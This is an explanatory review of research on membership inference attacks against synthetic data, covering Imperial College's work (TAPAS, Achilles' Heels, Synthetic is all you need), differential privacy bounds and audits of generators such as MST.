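# Membership inference attacks on synthetic data: the work of Imperial College's Computational Privacy Group

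## What synthetic data promises and how membership inference tests it

Synthetic data consists of artificial records that imitate real ones. Researchers want the data that statistical offices, health agencies and banks hold about individuals, but confidentiality prevents these institutions from sharing it. They can instead publish artificial records with roughly the same averages, proportions and correlations. A research group at Imperial College London, which called itself the Computational Privacy Group until 2025, has repeatedly tested whether this protects the people in the original data. Its main method is the membership inference attack, an attempt to infer from the published synthetic data whether a particular person's record was in the real data.

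### Fitting a model and sampling from it

A synthetic data generator works in two steps. It fits a model to the real dataset, setting the model's parameters so that they describe those records, and then it samples artificial records from the fitted model. A Bayesian network, which describes a dataset by linking each attribute to the few others that best predict it, shows how this goes. Bao, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Differential Privacy via Bayesian Networks*, use an example with three attributes: age, highest school grade and income. Their network links age to grade and grade to income, and leaves out any direct link between age and income:

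P(age, grade, income) = P(age) × P(grade | age) × P(income | grade)

Fitting the generator is mostly counting. The procedure measures how strongly pairs of attributes are related and chooses which ones to link. It then divides age into five-year bands and counts the people in each band, the grades within each age band, and the incomes within each grade. To make a synthetic person, it draws an age band from the first table, then a grade from the row for that age band, then an income from the row for that grade. Other generators use a neural network instead of tables, but they also fit first and then sample.

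Traditional anonymisation publishes real people's rows with the names removed and the details blurred. Sarmin, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) note in *Synthetic Data: Revisiting the Privacy-Utility Trade-off* that synthetic data has no one-to-one relationship between real records and published ones. Many people have concluded that nobody can be found in the data because no row belongs to a real person, which Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020) call a common argument in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*. Health Data Insight makes a similar claim in its *Background* to the Simulacrum, a set of artificial English cancer-registry records, which it says "cannot be used to identify a real person". The Simulacrum does have a further safeguard, since its makers sampled only from summaries of groups of at least 50 patients, according to Health Data Insight's *Synthetic data generation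 method*.

Without such a safeguard the argument is weak, because the tables come from real people. Suppose a woman is the only person in a dataset of 1,000 with a doctorate. Each synthetic record then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a doctorate, so a synthetic dataset of 1,000 records contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Any such record will also show her age band and income band, because the tables contain no one else with a doctorate. If she is removed and the model is fitted again, no synthetic record will show a doctorate. A doctorate in the synthetic data therefore reveals that she was in the original dataset, even though her row was never copied.

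### Why membership can be sensitive

Every patient in the registry behind the Simulacrum has had a tumour diagnosis, so anyone who learns that a neighbour's record is in a dataset of that kind also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

Geneticists ran into this problem when Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed, in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, that they could tell whether a given person's DNA was in a mixture, even if that person had contributed less than 0.1% of it. The same statistics work on the average gene frequencies that medical studies used to post online. In Church, Heeney and colleagues (2009), *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data*, the geneticist Martin Bobrow wrote that an outsider could, under very special circumstances, deduce that a named person was in a group of patients with a specific disease. The US National Institutes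 of Health and the Wellcome Trust ended public access even to the averages.

Critics of that reaction had a point, because the attacker must already have the target's genome, and obtaining it may be the worse intrusion. In 2019 the National Institutes of Health again allowed broad sharing of summary results from most studies, according to *Haplotype-based membership inference from summary genomic data*. The same reservation applies to synthetic data, where researchers usually assume that the attacker already knows the target's full record but not whether it was in the original data. Where membership reveals little, as with a random sample of a whole country, a successful attack may do little direct harm. It is still a useful test, because if a generator's output looks the same with and without a person, it cannot reveal anything that depends on that person's inclusion.

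### The privacy game

To measure how well an attack works, researchers play a game many times over between a challenger, who stands for the data holder, and an attacker. This is the version in a paper from the Imperial group, Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023), *Achilles' Heels*:

1. The players fix a target record, the one whose membership is in question.
2. The challenger draws n − 1 other records from the population.
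3. The challenger tosses a fair coin and adds either the target record or a random different record, so that the dataset has n records in both cases.
4. The challenger fits a generator to the dataset and samples a synthetic dataset from it.
5. The attacker sees the synthetic dataset and guesses whether the target record was in the real one.

Blind guessing wins half the rounds, and two rates describe an attacker who does better. The true positive rate is the share of rounds with the target in which the attacker answers "in", and the false positive rate is the same share for rounds without the target. In the example above, an attacker who answers "in" whenever a doctorate appears has a true positive rate of 63% and a false positive rate of zero, as long as the replacement record has no doctorate either.

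Most attacks produce a score, and the attacker answers "in" when the score is above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The AUC (area under the curve that plots one rate against the other) summarises all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that a random round with the target scores higher than a random round without it, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The doctorate attack has an AUC of about 0.63 + 0.37/2, or 0.82. The AUC doesn't show that this attacker is never wrong when answering "in", so the two rates are worth reporting too.

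### Shadow modelling

Real datasets seldom offer a rule as simple as the doctorate, so the attacker has to learn one, usually by shadow modelling. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced this method to attack classifiers. The idea is that similar models trained on similar data behave similarly, so an attacker can learn the rule from models they trained themselves, where they know which records were in the training data.

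An attacker targeting synthetic data needs auxiliary data (real records from the same population as the private ones) and must know the type of generator and its settings, but doesn't need access to the fitted model. The attacker draws many datasets from the auxiliary data, each with one record fewer than the private dataset, then adds the target record to half of them and a different random record to each of the others. The attacker fits a generator to every dataset, samples synthetic data from each generator, labels the samples IN or OUT according to whether the target was included, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The attacker then applies the classifier to the synthetic dataset that the data holder published. State-of-the-art attacks often fit thousands of generators for a single target.

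The attack is difficult because the classifier has to judge a whole dataset at once. Shokri and his co-authors could give their classifier a short list of confidence values, but here the input is a thousand rows from one random draw, and one person's influence on them may be tiny. Stadler and colleagues therefore reduced each synthetic dataset to a list of numbers, using either simple summary statistics, a histogram of every attribute, or the correlations between attributes. The attack can succeed only if the target affects the numbers the attacker chose, so a failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because a better choice of numbers might have worked.

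### Differential privacy

Differential privacy addresses this weakness by limiting all attacks at once, including those that nobody has thought of. A generator G is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[G(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[G(D′) ∈ S]

If S is the set of outputs for which an attacker answers "in", the inequality limits the attacker's true positive rate to e^ε times the false positive rate. With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 10%, the attacker correctly identifies at most 27% of members. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 11%. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the inequality allows a nearly perfect attack. Calling a generator differentially private therefore means little without giving the value of ε.

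Bao and colleagues say that two datasets "differ in one record" when one has an extra record. The privacy game instead replaces one record with another. Under their definition, this takes two steps, a removal and an addition, which doubles the exponent.

The plain Bayesian network fails the definition for every ε, because doctorates appear with probability 63% in one case and zero in the other. PrivBayes, the private version that Bao and colleagues describe, adds random noise both to the scores that decide the links and to the counts in the tables. With this noise, a doctorate may appear when nobody in the data has one, or be missing when somebody does. (Their version also permits a small additive slack, δ, on the right-hand side.) The noise also makes the model describe everybody less accurately.

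### The "Groundhog Day" study

Stadler and Troncoso, at EPFL in Switzerland, and Oprisanu, at University College London, were the first to measure how much privacy people gain when a data holder publishes synthetic data instead of the real data. They tested five generators on Texas hospital discharges and Adult, a standard benchmark on incomes. Three of the generators were ordinary, including a Bayesian network, and two, PrivBayes and PATE-GAN, were differentially private. Each private dataset had 1,000 records, and the attacker had 10,000 auxiliary records. For each data source, they attacked five random records and five hand-picked outliers with rare or extreme values. They reported "privacy gain", which is 1 minus the gap between the attack's true and false positive rates. A gain of 1 means the attacker learns nothing, and 0 means publishing the real data would have been no worse.

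The ordinary generators protected the random records almost perfectly, but not the outliers. When the attacker used simple summary statistics, four of the five Texas outliers had an average gain below 0.8, and one had a gain below 0.005 when the generator was CTGAN, a neural network. A data holder could not have predicted who was exposed, because that changed with the statistics the attacker used. On the Adult data, a generator that samples every attribute independently gave a gain of at least 0.64 when the attacker used summary statistics. When the attacker used correlations instead, the lowest gain fell below 0.32 and belonged to a different person.

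The differentially private generators, run at ε = 0.1, also failed at first. Subtracting the false positive rate from both sides of the limit above shows that the gap between the rates can be at most e^ε − 1, so the gain should have been at least 0.89. Two Texas outliers had a gain below 0.1. The available code read the range of each numeric column and the list of categories directly from the private data, without adding noise, so someone with an enormous hospital bill could stretch the range and visibly change the output. Once the researchers supplied ranges and categories from elsewhere, most targets met the bound, but the researchers could not fully explain why the rest did not.

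The repair made the data less useful. For the Bayesian network, outside ranges raised the average error in one mean hospital charge from about 9,000 to 215,000. Synthetic data was also worse for training a classifier of patients' mortality risk, which reached 72.2% accuracy with 1,000 real records, 70.5% with traditionally anonymised records, 68.0% with the Bayesian network's data and 62.0% with PrivBayes data, even at ε = 10. Stadler and colleagues concluded that synthetic data offers no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than the older methods, and a less predictable one. They argued that data faithful enough for studying unusual people also lets an attacker find them. Their case rests more on usefulness and predictability than on privacy itself. Traditional anonymisation left three of the five Texas outliers with a gain of 0.3 or less against at least one attack, and the Bayesian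 network protected those three better.

Sarmin and colleagues dispute much of this. They point out that the small samples without the target contained no comparable outliers, so the attacker only had to notice that some extreme patient was present. When they put a different outlier in the target's place, false positives rose sharply. They also object that the study capped extreme values before traditional anonymisation but not before synthesis. With capping before both, synthetic data performed better than traditional anonymisation.

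The point about capping is fair, and it weakens the comparison between methods. The point about outliers is partly right, because in a population with many very expensive patients, a huge bill in the synthetic data does not single out one of them. But they left the attacker's training unchanged, so it was never trained to tell two outliers apart, and a retrained attacker might do somewhat better. Their explanation of the differential privacy failures is less convincing. They attribute the failures to the different distributions of the datasets with and without the outlier, but the definition of differential privacy covers every pair of datasets that differ in one record, however unusual that record is. Even with the exponent doubled to account for replacing one record with another, the gain should have been at least 0.78.

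### The Imperial group and the authorship of the work

Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye directs the Imperial group, which renamed itself the AI Security and Privacy Lab on 17 November 2025 (*CPG is now AI Security and Privacy Lab*, 2025). Its *Team* page lists Matthieu Meeus and Nataša Krčo among its PhD students. Ana-Maria Creţu and Florent Guépin are former PhD students, listed on its *Alumni* page with the years 2023 and 2025 respectively.

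The group builds on TAPAS, an open-source toolbox of privacy attacks developed outside Imperial. In *TAPAS*, Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues (2022) give affiliations at the Alan Turing Institute, the Office for National Statistics and the universities of Oxford, Glasgow and Edinburgh. The first author, Florimond Houssiau, was a PhD student in de Montjoye's group, which lists him as a 2021 alumnus. He was a postdoctoral researcher at the Turing Institute when he and Creţu presented a joint paper in 2022. His later publications with his former colleagues include a 2024 review of anonymisation, which appears in Creţu's *News archive*.

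Meeus, Guépin, Creţu and de Montjoye, all at Imperial, wrote *Achilles' Heels*. They used the strongest attack from TAPAS, which Houssiau and his co-authors had tried on a single outlier, and found that it consistently beat the alternatives in their own experiments. They added a second attack, which trains directly on the synthetic records, and a method for choosing the target records.

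## What the attacker is assumed to know: TAPAS and attacks without outside data

How much an attacker can learn from synthetic data depends on what they already know. A threat model describes the attacker's assumed knowledge and goal. In TAPAS, Houssiau and colleagues split the threat model into three parts that a user can change separately: the attacker's knowledge of the private data, their knowledge of the generator, and their goal.

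### The parts of a threat model

TAPAS has two standard settings for what the attacker knows about the private data. With auxiliary knowledge, the attacker has auxiliary data from which to draw plausible private datasets. With exact knowledge, the attacker knows that the private dataset is one of two candidates that differ in a single record, and has to decide which. Hardly any real attacker knows that much, but differential privacy guarantees protection even then, so exact knowledge is the right setting for testing that guarantee.

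Knowledge of the generator comes in four grades:

- A no-box attacker knows nothing about how the data holder made the synthetic data.
- A black-box attacker can run the same procedure on any dataset and look at the output, but can't see the model that the data holder fitted.
- An uncertain-box attacker knows the procedure but not all its settings, and has only a probability for each possible setting.
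- A white-box attacker also sees the fitted model's parameters, such as the tables of a Bayesian network.

Most studies assume a black-box attacker. Houssiau and colleagues consider this consistent with good security practice, because a safeguard should still work after outsiders learn the method.

An attacker's goal may be membership inference, attribute inference or reconstruction of the whole private dataset. TAPAS covers the first two, and its developers have left reconstruction for later. In attribute inference, as TAPAS's *Modelling Threats* defines it, the attacker knows that the target is in the data, knows all but one of the target's attributes, and tries to infer the last. Success is harder to interpret than in membership inference, because an attacker can guess that a farmer owns a car if nearly all farmers in the district do, even if that farmer was never in the data. Houssiau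 and colleagues therefore assign the target's sensitive attribute at random, so that patterns in the population can't help the attack.

### From near matches to counting queries

The simplest attacks in TAPAS look for synthetic records close to the target, or for an exact copy. Common records can turn up by chance, so a copy indicates a leak only if it is more likely to appear when the target is in the real data. Other attacks fit a model to the synthetic data and use it to estimate how probable the target is, since the generator may have overfitted to its training data. The remaining attacks use shadow modelling.

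The example in TAPAS's *Quick Start* runs the shadow-modelling attack of Stadler and colleagues against a "generator" that outputs the private records unchanged. This generator offers no privacy, yet the attack's AUC in the sample results is 0.53, close to guessing. TAPAS's developers attribute this mostly to the choice of summary statistics, and they recommend running many attacks.

Houssiau and colleagues' own contribution is to use statistics built around the target. For a target record t and a set of attributes S, a counting query counts the synthetic records that match t on every attribute in S. They divide the count by the size of the dataset D:

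Q(t, S) = (number of records x in D with xₛ = tₛ for every s in S) / |D|

An invented dataset of five people shows why this works. It contains records A to D and either the target or a replacement.

| Record | Age | Area | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30s | urban | teacher |
| B | 30s | urban | nurse |
| C | 70s | urban | teacher |
| D | 30s | rural | teacher |
| Target | 70s | rural | nurse |
| Replacement | 30s | urban | teacher |

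Only the target's combinations of values are rare, since other people are also in their seventies, live in the country or work as nurses. Suppose the generator is a Bayesian network without noise that links age to area and area to job, and that it produces five synthetic records. The next table gives the number of matches in the real data and the average number in the synthetic data.

| Attributes matched | Real data, without → with target | Synthetic data, without → with target |
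|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 → 2 | 1 → 2 |
| Area | 1 → 2 | 1 → 2 |
| Job | 1 → 2 | 1 → 2 |
| Age and area | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Area and job | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Age and job | 0 → 1 | 0.25 → 0.83 |
| All three | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0.5 |

Her presence raises every real count by one. The network preserves most of these increases in full, but it reproduces the combination of age and job less accurately, because it doesn't link them directly, and it halves the expected number of exact copies. If she is in the data, each synthetic record has a 10% chance of being a copy of her, so an attacker who looks for a copy finds one in 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of synthetic datasets. A match on age and area appears in 67% of them, and a match on either age and area or area and job appears in 83%. None of these matches can appear if the replacement takes her place, so an attacker can detect her more often by combining several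 counts.

In a realistic dataset, one person changes each count much less, so the attacker needs many counts. Fifteen attributes can be combined into 2¹⁵, or 32,768, sets. TAPAS picks sets at random, and the classifier learns which counts matter.

### Effective epsilon

An attack's success also gives a figure to set against the ε that a differentially private generator promises. Houssiau and colleagues define the effective epsilon, for a given δ, as

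ε_eff = ln max { (TPR − δ) / FPR , (1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR) }

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates of whichever attack makes the result largest. The first fraction compares right and wrong answers of "in", and the other does the same for answers of "out". Take δ = 0, a true positive rate of 0.30 and a false positive rate of 0.10. The fractions are 0.30/0.10 = 3 and 0.90/0.70 ≈ 1.29, and ln 3 is about 1.10. A generator that allows this attack can't satisfy differential privacy with any ε below 1.10.

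Nobody can try every attack, so a test gives only a lower bound on privacy leakage. To avoid overstating the attack's success, Houssiau and colleagues choose the best attack and threshold using 10% of the test datasets, then use the other 90% to estimate the bound.

They tried this on MST, a differentially private generator that won a US government competition. MST counts the values of each attribute and of selected pairs of attributes, adds noise to the counts, and produces records that fit them. The private data was drawn from a 1% sample of the 2011 census of England and Wales. The attacker knew 499 records exactly and had to decide whether the 500th was an outlying target or another particular person. With 1,000 synthetic datasets for training and 2,500 for testing, the attack using counting queries reached an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for the attack of Stadler and colleagues.

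MST ran at ε = 10, but the estimated effective epsilon had a 95% confidence interval of 0.86 to 1.39. Even the upper end corresponds to a true positive rate only four times the false positive rate, while ε = 10 allows a ratio of 22,000. The interval applies only to this attack, and a better attack could give a higher estimate.

### Why the estimate fell so far below the promise

Houssiau and colleagues offered three possible explanations but did not settle on one. The mathematical analysis behind MST's ε may be too cautious. The analysis may be exact for the worst possible pair of datasets but not for randomly chosen census records. Or the attack may miss information in the synthetic data.

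With a couple of thousand test datasets, the test could not have returned an effective epsilon of 10. Even if the attack made no errors, the test could establish only about 6, because a few errors might have turned up in a longer run. That limit doesn't explain an AUC of 0.70, which is far from perfect.

Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024), in *What do you want from theory alone?*, came closer to an answer by auditing two versions of MST, fitting 10,000 models per experiment. At ε = 4, a black-box attack using counting queries on the synthetic data found essentially no leak in either version, even on tiny worst-case datasets designed to expose the target. When the attacker could also see the noisy counts inside the fitted model, the estimated ε rose to 2.06 for the original version and to more than 3 for the one in the Smartnoise library. The privacy analysis therefore can't greatly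 overstate how much the fitted model leaks.

Their black-box attack did succeed against an implementation with a programming error. On ordinary data, the Smartnoise version read the list of categories from the private records, a flaw much like the one Stadler and colleagues had found in other generators. Against this version, the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.95 and an effective epsilon far above the promised value.

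Annamalai and colleagues attributed the zeros mainly to weak attacks, but their results could also mean that keeping the model secret protects people. The privacy guarantee covers the fitted model, and sampling from it adds more randomness. Pierquin, Bellet and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data*, proved that this randomness can add protection in a simple case. If a data holder feeds random inputs to a private linear regression and publishes only a few of the outputs, those outputs leak less than the model would. The extra protection disappears if the attacker can choose the inputs, and the proof doesn't cover generators like MST.

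A newer audit of MST makes it less likely that real protection from sampling is the general explanation. *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM* (Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych, 2026) compared a dataset of ten identical records with the same ten plus one that differed in every attribute. It measured leakage as μ, the distance between two bell curves of standard deviation 1, chosen so that the curves are as hard to tell apart as the generator's outputs with and without the extra record. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, MST's internal accounting allows a μ of 0.45, and an attacker who saw only synthetic data achieved about 0.43 when the generator used pairs of attributes. A μ of 0.45 corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.62, so an attack can look weak even when the leak is at the permitted limit. Ganev and colleagues attribute earlier estimates of zero at this ε to an unstable way of choosing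 the attack's threshold.

The 2024 audit alone is inconclusive, but the two audits together are strong evidence that the analysis is not overcautious. The newer audit is limited because it fixed in advance which attributes MST would combine, and because it released 50 synthetic records from a dataset of 10 or 11, which helps an attacker average out the randomness of sampling. Neither audit repeated the census test at ε = 10. The gap in that test probably comes from ordinary data and an imperfect attack, but how much each contributes is unknown.

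Later work shows that better attacks were possible. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data* (Golob, Pentyala and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that focuses on the statistics that MST and similar generators are likely to preserve. It was more accurate than other leading attacks and orders of magnitude faster.

### Attacking without real data

In all these audits the attacker knows a great deal, and even the usual assumption that the attacker has auxiliary data is open to objection. Hospital records and bank transactions are scarce and specific to a place, a disease or a set of customers, so an outsider may have nothing comparable. The objection also has legal weight, because the test in European law is based on the means an attacker is "reasonably likely" to use.

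One reply is that a data holder should assume the attacker has data similar to the holder's own. Van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, point out that publishers control their own data but not what similar data an attacker may acquire. They also argue that an attacker needs such data. If synthetic records cluster around some point, the generator may have overfitted to a person there, or the real population may also cluster there, and an attacker can't tell which from the synthetic data alone.

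Imperial's Guépin, Meeus and colleagues (2023) replaced the auxiliary records with synthetic ones in *Synthetic is all you need*. In their most restricted scenario, the attacker has only the published dataset. The attacker fits a new generator to it and samples records from that generator to build 2,000 "shadow datasets", half of which include the target. The rest of the attack is ordinary shadow modelling.

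In a less restricted scenario, the attacker can draw as many records as they like from the data holder's fitted generator. A data holder might allow this for users who want large amounts of training data. Guépin and colleagues call this "black-box" access. It gives the attacker more than black-box knowledge does in TAPAS, where the attacker can run the procedure but can't draw from the model fitted to the private data.

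They tested two generators, a Bayesian network and Synthpop, which predicts attributes with decision trees. Each private dataset had 1,000 records from either the UK census sample or Adult. The table shows mean accuracy for counting queries and for the attack from *Achilles' Heels* that trains directly on the synthetic records. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| What the attacker has | Counting queries | Training on the records |
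|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary real records | about 77% | about 72% |
| Access to the fitted generator | 65.5% | 63.3% |
| Published synthetic data only | 62.8% | 60.2% |
| Hypothetical upper bound | 85.8% | 81.2% |

Without auxiliary data, the attacker loses about half of the advantage over guessing. Access to the fitted generator adds little beyond the published data, and an attacker with that access was about as accurate drawing 5,000 records as drawing 100,000.

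These results don't refute van Breugel and colleagues' point about clusters. Guépin's attacker doesn't know the population, but partly makes up for this by knowing which fitting procedure the data holder used. The attacker can therefore test how the generator's output changes when the target is added.

### Double counting

Guépin and colleagues attribute much of the lost accuracy to a problem they call double counting. The problem does not arise if the target was absent from the private data, because the published records then carry no trace of her. The attacker builds shadow datasets from those records, adds her to half of the datasets, and correctly trains the classifier to distinguish no trace of her from one trace.

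If the target was in the private data, her record may already have influenced the published records, and through them all the shadow datasets built from them. Adding her record to half of these datasets then trains the classifier to distinguish data her record has influenced once from data it has influenced twice. In the five-person example, the synthetic data might contain a rural person in their seventies because of her. The attacker's "out" datasets would then also contain such people, and the classifier would learn to treat them as normal. It would therefore tend to label the published data "out" incorrectly.

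To measure how much this problem reduced the attack's accuracy, the researchers removed it artificially. Whenever the target's record was in the private data, they fitted a second generator to the same data with that record replaced by another, and gave the attacker this generator's output to build shadow datasets. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 85.8%. Rounds without the target were the same in both set-ups, so the whole gain must come from rounds with the target, where the attacker's success rate rose by about 40 percentage points.

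No real attacker can do this, because building the twin requires the private data and knowing whether the target is in it. The 85.8% is an upper bound only for existing attacks, not a mathematical limit. It exceeds the result with auxiliary data, which makes sense because the twin's output reflects the other 999 people in this particular dataset, whereas auxiliary records describe only the population they came from. Guépin and colleagues suggest that an attacker could delete synthetic records close to the target before building shadow datasets, but they warn that this might bias the data, and they did not test it.

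### What the attacker still needs

The attacker in Guépin and colleagues' work needs the target's full record to build the counting queries, and must know the type of generator. Their conclusion that an attacker can extract sensitive information from published synthetic data "without any additional information" is therefore too strong.

The accuracy figures also cover only the ten people in each dataset with the highest vulnerability scores, meaning those furthest from their nearest neighbours. In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) report that a panel of privacy experts agreed that evaluators should measure disclosure over all records rather than over a preselected vulnerable group. Ten people are enough to show that a release can expose someone, but not to estimate how many it exposes. The study also reports accuracy in a game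 where half the rounds include the target, so it doesn't show how far to trust an answer of "in" when few of the candidates are members.

The most disputed remaining assumption is that the attacker knows the generator. Ward, Wang and Cheng (2025), in *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks*, argue that a data holder can defeat shadow modelling simply by not naming the generator. Their attack works without this knowledge. It estimates how probable the synthetic data are given a set of real reference records, adds the target to that set, and checks whether the probability rises. But the reference records are auxiliary data, so the attack still relies on the assumption that Guépin and colleagues removed.

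Keeping the settings secret may not help much either. In *TAMIS*, Andrey, Le Bars and Tommasi (2025) measure the correlations in the synthetic data to estimate which pairs of attributes MST linked, without knowing any of MST's settings. They still need to know that the data holder used MST, and they need auxiliary data to score the targets.

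## Which records are most at risk: the "Achilles' Heels" method

Shadow modelling must be repeated for every target record, because half of the shadow datasets must contain that record. In *Achilles' Heels*, a single attack took Meeus and colleagues between 1.5 and 6 hours on dedicated computers, depending on the dataset and the generator. At that rate, attacking every record in a dataset of only 1,000 would take about two to eight months. Auditors therefore test a few records, and which ones they pick can affect whether a generator looks safe.

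### Two earlier ways to choose

Stadler and colleagues chose their outliers by looking at one attribute at a time. Meeus and colleagues applied this rule by counting a record as an outlier if it had a rare category or a number in the top 5% of its column. Houssiau and colleagues chose the record with the lowest likelihood, which they calculated by multiplying together the frequencies of the record's values. This product is the record's true probability only if the attributes are independent, which they seldom are.

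Both rules can overlook a rare combination of common values. For example, suppose that 10% of a population are over 75, 10% are teenagers, 10% are widowed, 20% are retired and 50% have jobs. A search for rare values finds nothing. The likelihood rule gives a retired widow over 75 a product of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, and a widowed teenager with a job 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005. It therefore ranks the retired widow as more unusual, although many people are like her and hardly any teenagers are widowed.

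### The vulnerability score

Meeus and colleagues instead measure how far a record lies from the records most like it. Earlier research on classifiers had found that isolated records were easier to attack. The vulnerability score of a record x is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours in the private dataset:

V(x) = [d(x, x₁) + d(x, x₂) + … + d(x, xₖ)] / k

Here x₁ to xₖ are the nearest other records, d is the distance between two records, and k is 5 in the main experiments. The data holder ranks every record by its score and runs the computationally intensive attack only on those at the top. Scoring requires no generators, but it does require the private data, so it is a tool for auditors rather than attackers.

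The distance treats categories and numbers separately:

d(x, y) = 1 − (F_cat / F) × cos(h(x), h(y)) − (F_cont / F) × cos(c(x), c(y))

F_cat and F_cont are the numbers of categorical and continuous attributes, and F is the total. h(x) encodes each categorical value as a row of zeros with a single 1, and c(x) holds the record's continuous values, with every column rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The cosine (cos) is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If all the attributes are categorical, the cosine equals the share of attributes on which two records agree, so the distance is the share on which they differ.

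The UK census sample has 17 attributes, all categorical. Suppose one man's five nearest neighbours differ from him on 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 attributes. The mean is 1.8, so his score is 1.8/17, or 0.106. If all five were identical to him, he would score zero. A woman whose nearest neighbours differ from her on 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9 attributes scores 7.8/17, or 0.459. She may rank near the top even if each of her values is common.

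The formula has a flaw when attributes are continuous. Because the cosine ignores size, two people with the same categories and rescaled values of (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.8) are at distance zero. Meeus and colleagues wrongly state that the distance is zero only for identical records. The flaw seems to have done little harm in the one setup where they tried alternatives, Synthpop on the Adult data. Ordinary straight-line distance, which doesn't have this flaw, picked records that were about equally easy to attack. Changing k to anything between 1 and 50 also made little difference.

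### How much the choice changes the verdict

Meeus and colleagues compared the rules by using each to choose ten targets from the census sample and ten from Adult, which has nine categorical and six continuous attributes. They also chose ten at random. For every target, they fitted 4,000 shadow generators to datasets of 1,000 records, trained the counting-query attack, and tested it on 200 further datasets. They extended the attack to continuous attributes by counting synthetic records at or below the target's value. The table gives the mean AUC for each group of ten. BayNet is the Bayesian network without noise.

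| How the targets were chosen | Census, Synthpop | Census, BayNet | Adult, Synthpop | Adult, BayNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.732 | 0.535 | 0.613 | 0.618 |
| Rare value | 0.802 | 0.644 | 0.699 | 0.704 |
| Lowest likelihood | 0.790 | 0.731 | 0.742 | 0.787 |
| Vulnerability score | 0.879 | 0.858 | 0.804 | 0.810 |

An auditor who tested BayNet on ten random census records would get an AUC of 0.535 and might well approve the generator. The same attack on the ten highest-scoring records has an AUC of 0.858.

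The score raises the AUC by an average of 7.2 percentage points over the better of the two earlier rules in each column. For BayNet, the gain is 12.7 points on the census but only 2.3 on Adult. Chance could easily explain the Adult gain, because the AUCs of the ten high-scoring records there had a standard deviation of 0.11. On the census, the AUCs of records chosen by the score also varied about half as much as those of records chosen by likelihood.

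A rule might do well only because it suits one particular attack, so the researchers built a second attack, called target attention, that works differently. It feeds a neural network the 100 distinct synthetic records closest to the target, along with the number of copies of each. The network learns how much weight to give each record based on the target, so the attacker doesn't have to choose beforehand which statistics to compute. It then sums the weighted records into one summary of the dataset and turns that summary into a probability of membership.

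This attack was weaker on the high-scoring records than the attack based on counting queries, with AUCs from 0.737 to 0.838, but the records selected by the score were again the most exposed group in all four setups. Meeus and colleagues report an average gain of 5.2 points, although the means in their table give a gain of 4.2 over the best earlier rule. The test is not fully independent of the score, because target attention uses the same distance to select the closest synthetic records.

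They also attacked PrivBayes, the differentially private version of the Bayesian network. The attack worked quite well at ε = 100, found some exposed records at ε = 10, and failed at ε = 1. Where it worked, the score picked out more vulnerable records than the other rules did. The privacy guarantee at ε = 1 still would not rule out an attack with an AUC of at least 0.73.

### Exposed records with low scores

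The experiment had at most 40 targets per setup, too few to show how many exposed records the score misses. To find out for one setup, BayNet on Adult, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) attacked all 1,000 records in a dataset in *The DCR Delusion*, using 1,000 shadow generators for each record. The attack reached an AUC of at least 0.8 for 54 records and at least 0.6 for 200.

The 100 records with the highest scores were more exposed than records chosen at random, but Yao and colleagues found many vulnerable records outside this group. A list of 100 could include at most half of the 200 vulnerable records. Random choice is still worse for finding the most exposed records. An auditor who picked ten of the 1,000 records at random would have a 57% chance of missing all 54 of them.

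One likely reason for the misses is that the distance gives every attribute equal weight. The only person in a dataset with a doctorate may be ordinary in all other respects. If her neighbours differ from her only on that one attribute out of 17, she scores 0.059, less than the man in the census example, yet a single synthetic record with a doctorate can reveal that she was in the dataset. The older search for rare values would find her. An auditor who can run only a few dozen attacks would do better to choose targets using several rules than to rely on the score alone.

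Other researchers have nevertheless adopted the score. *Privacy-Preserving Tabular Synthetic Data Generation Using TabularARGN* (2025) describes auditing a neural-network generator by attacking only high-scoring records, on the grounds that this ensures a test of worst-case risk. Given the check of all 1,000 records, "ensures" is too strong, because the score finds vulnerable records with little computation but doesn't guarantee finding the most vulnerable one.

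If testing every record took little computation, there would be no need to choose which ones to test. In *Free Record-Level Privacy Risk Evaluation Through Artifact-Based Methods*, Pollock, Shilov and colleagues, also at Imperial, propose a way to find a machine-learning model's most vulnerable training samples without training hundreds of shadow models. Their method is for machine-learning models in general rather than for generators of tabular data.

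### The same record in a different dataset

A person's neighbours depend on who else is in the dataset. A 90-year-old farmer may be one of four in one sample of 1,000 people and the only one in the next. The privacy game in *Achilles' Heels* hides this variation because the challenger draws new records to go with the target's in every round. In *Lost in the Averages*, Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) argue that the resulting figure is an average over datasets that nobody will publish, whereas a data holder needs to know the risk in its own dataset.

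Their alternative keeps the dataset fixed. In half the rounds, the challenger fits the generator to the real dataset, and in the other half to the same dataset with the target record replaced by a random record from outside it. The rounds differ only in the generator's randomness and the choice of replacement record. The attacker is no stronger than before and still trains on auxiliary data.

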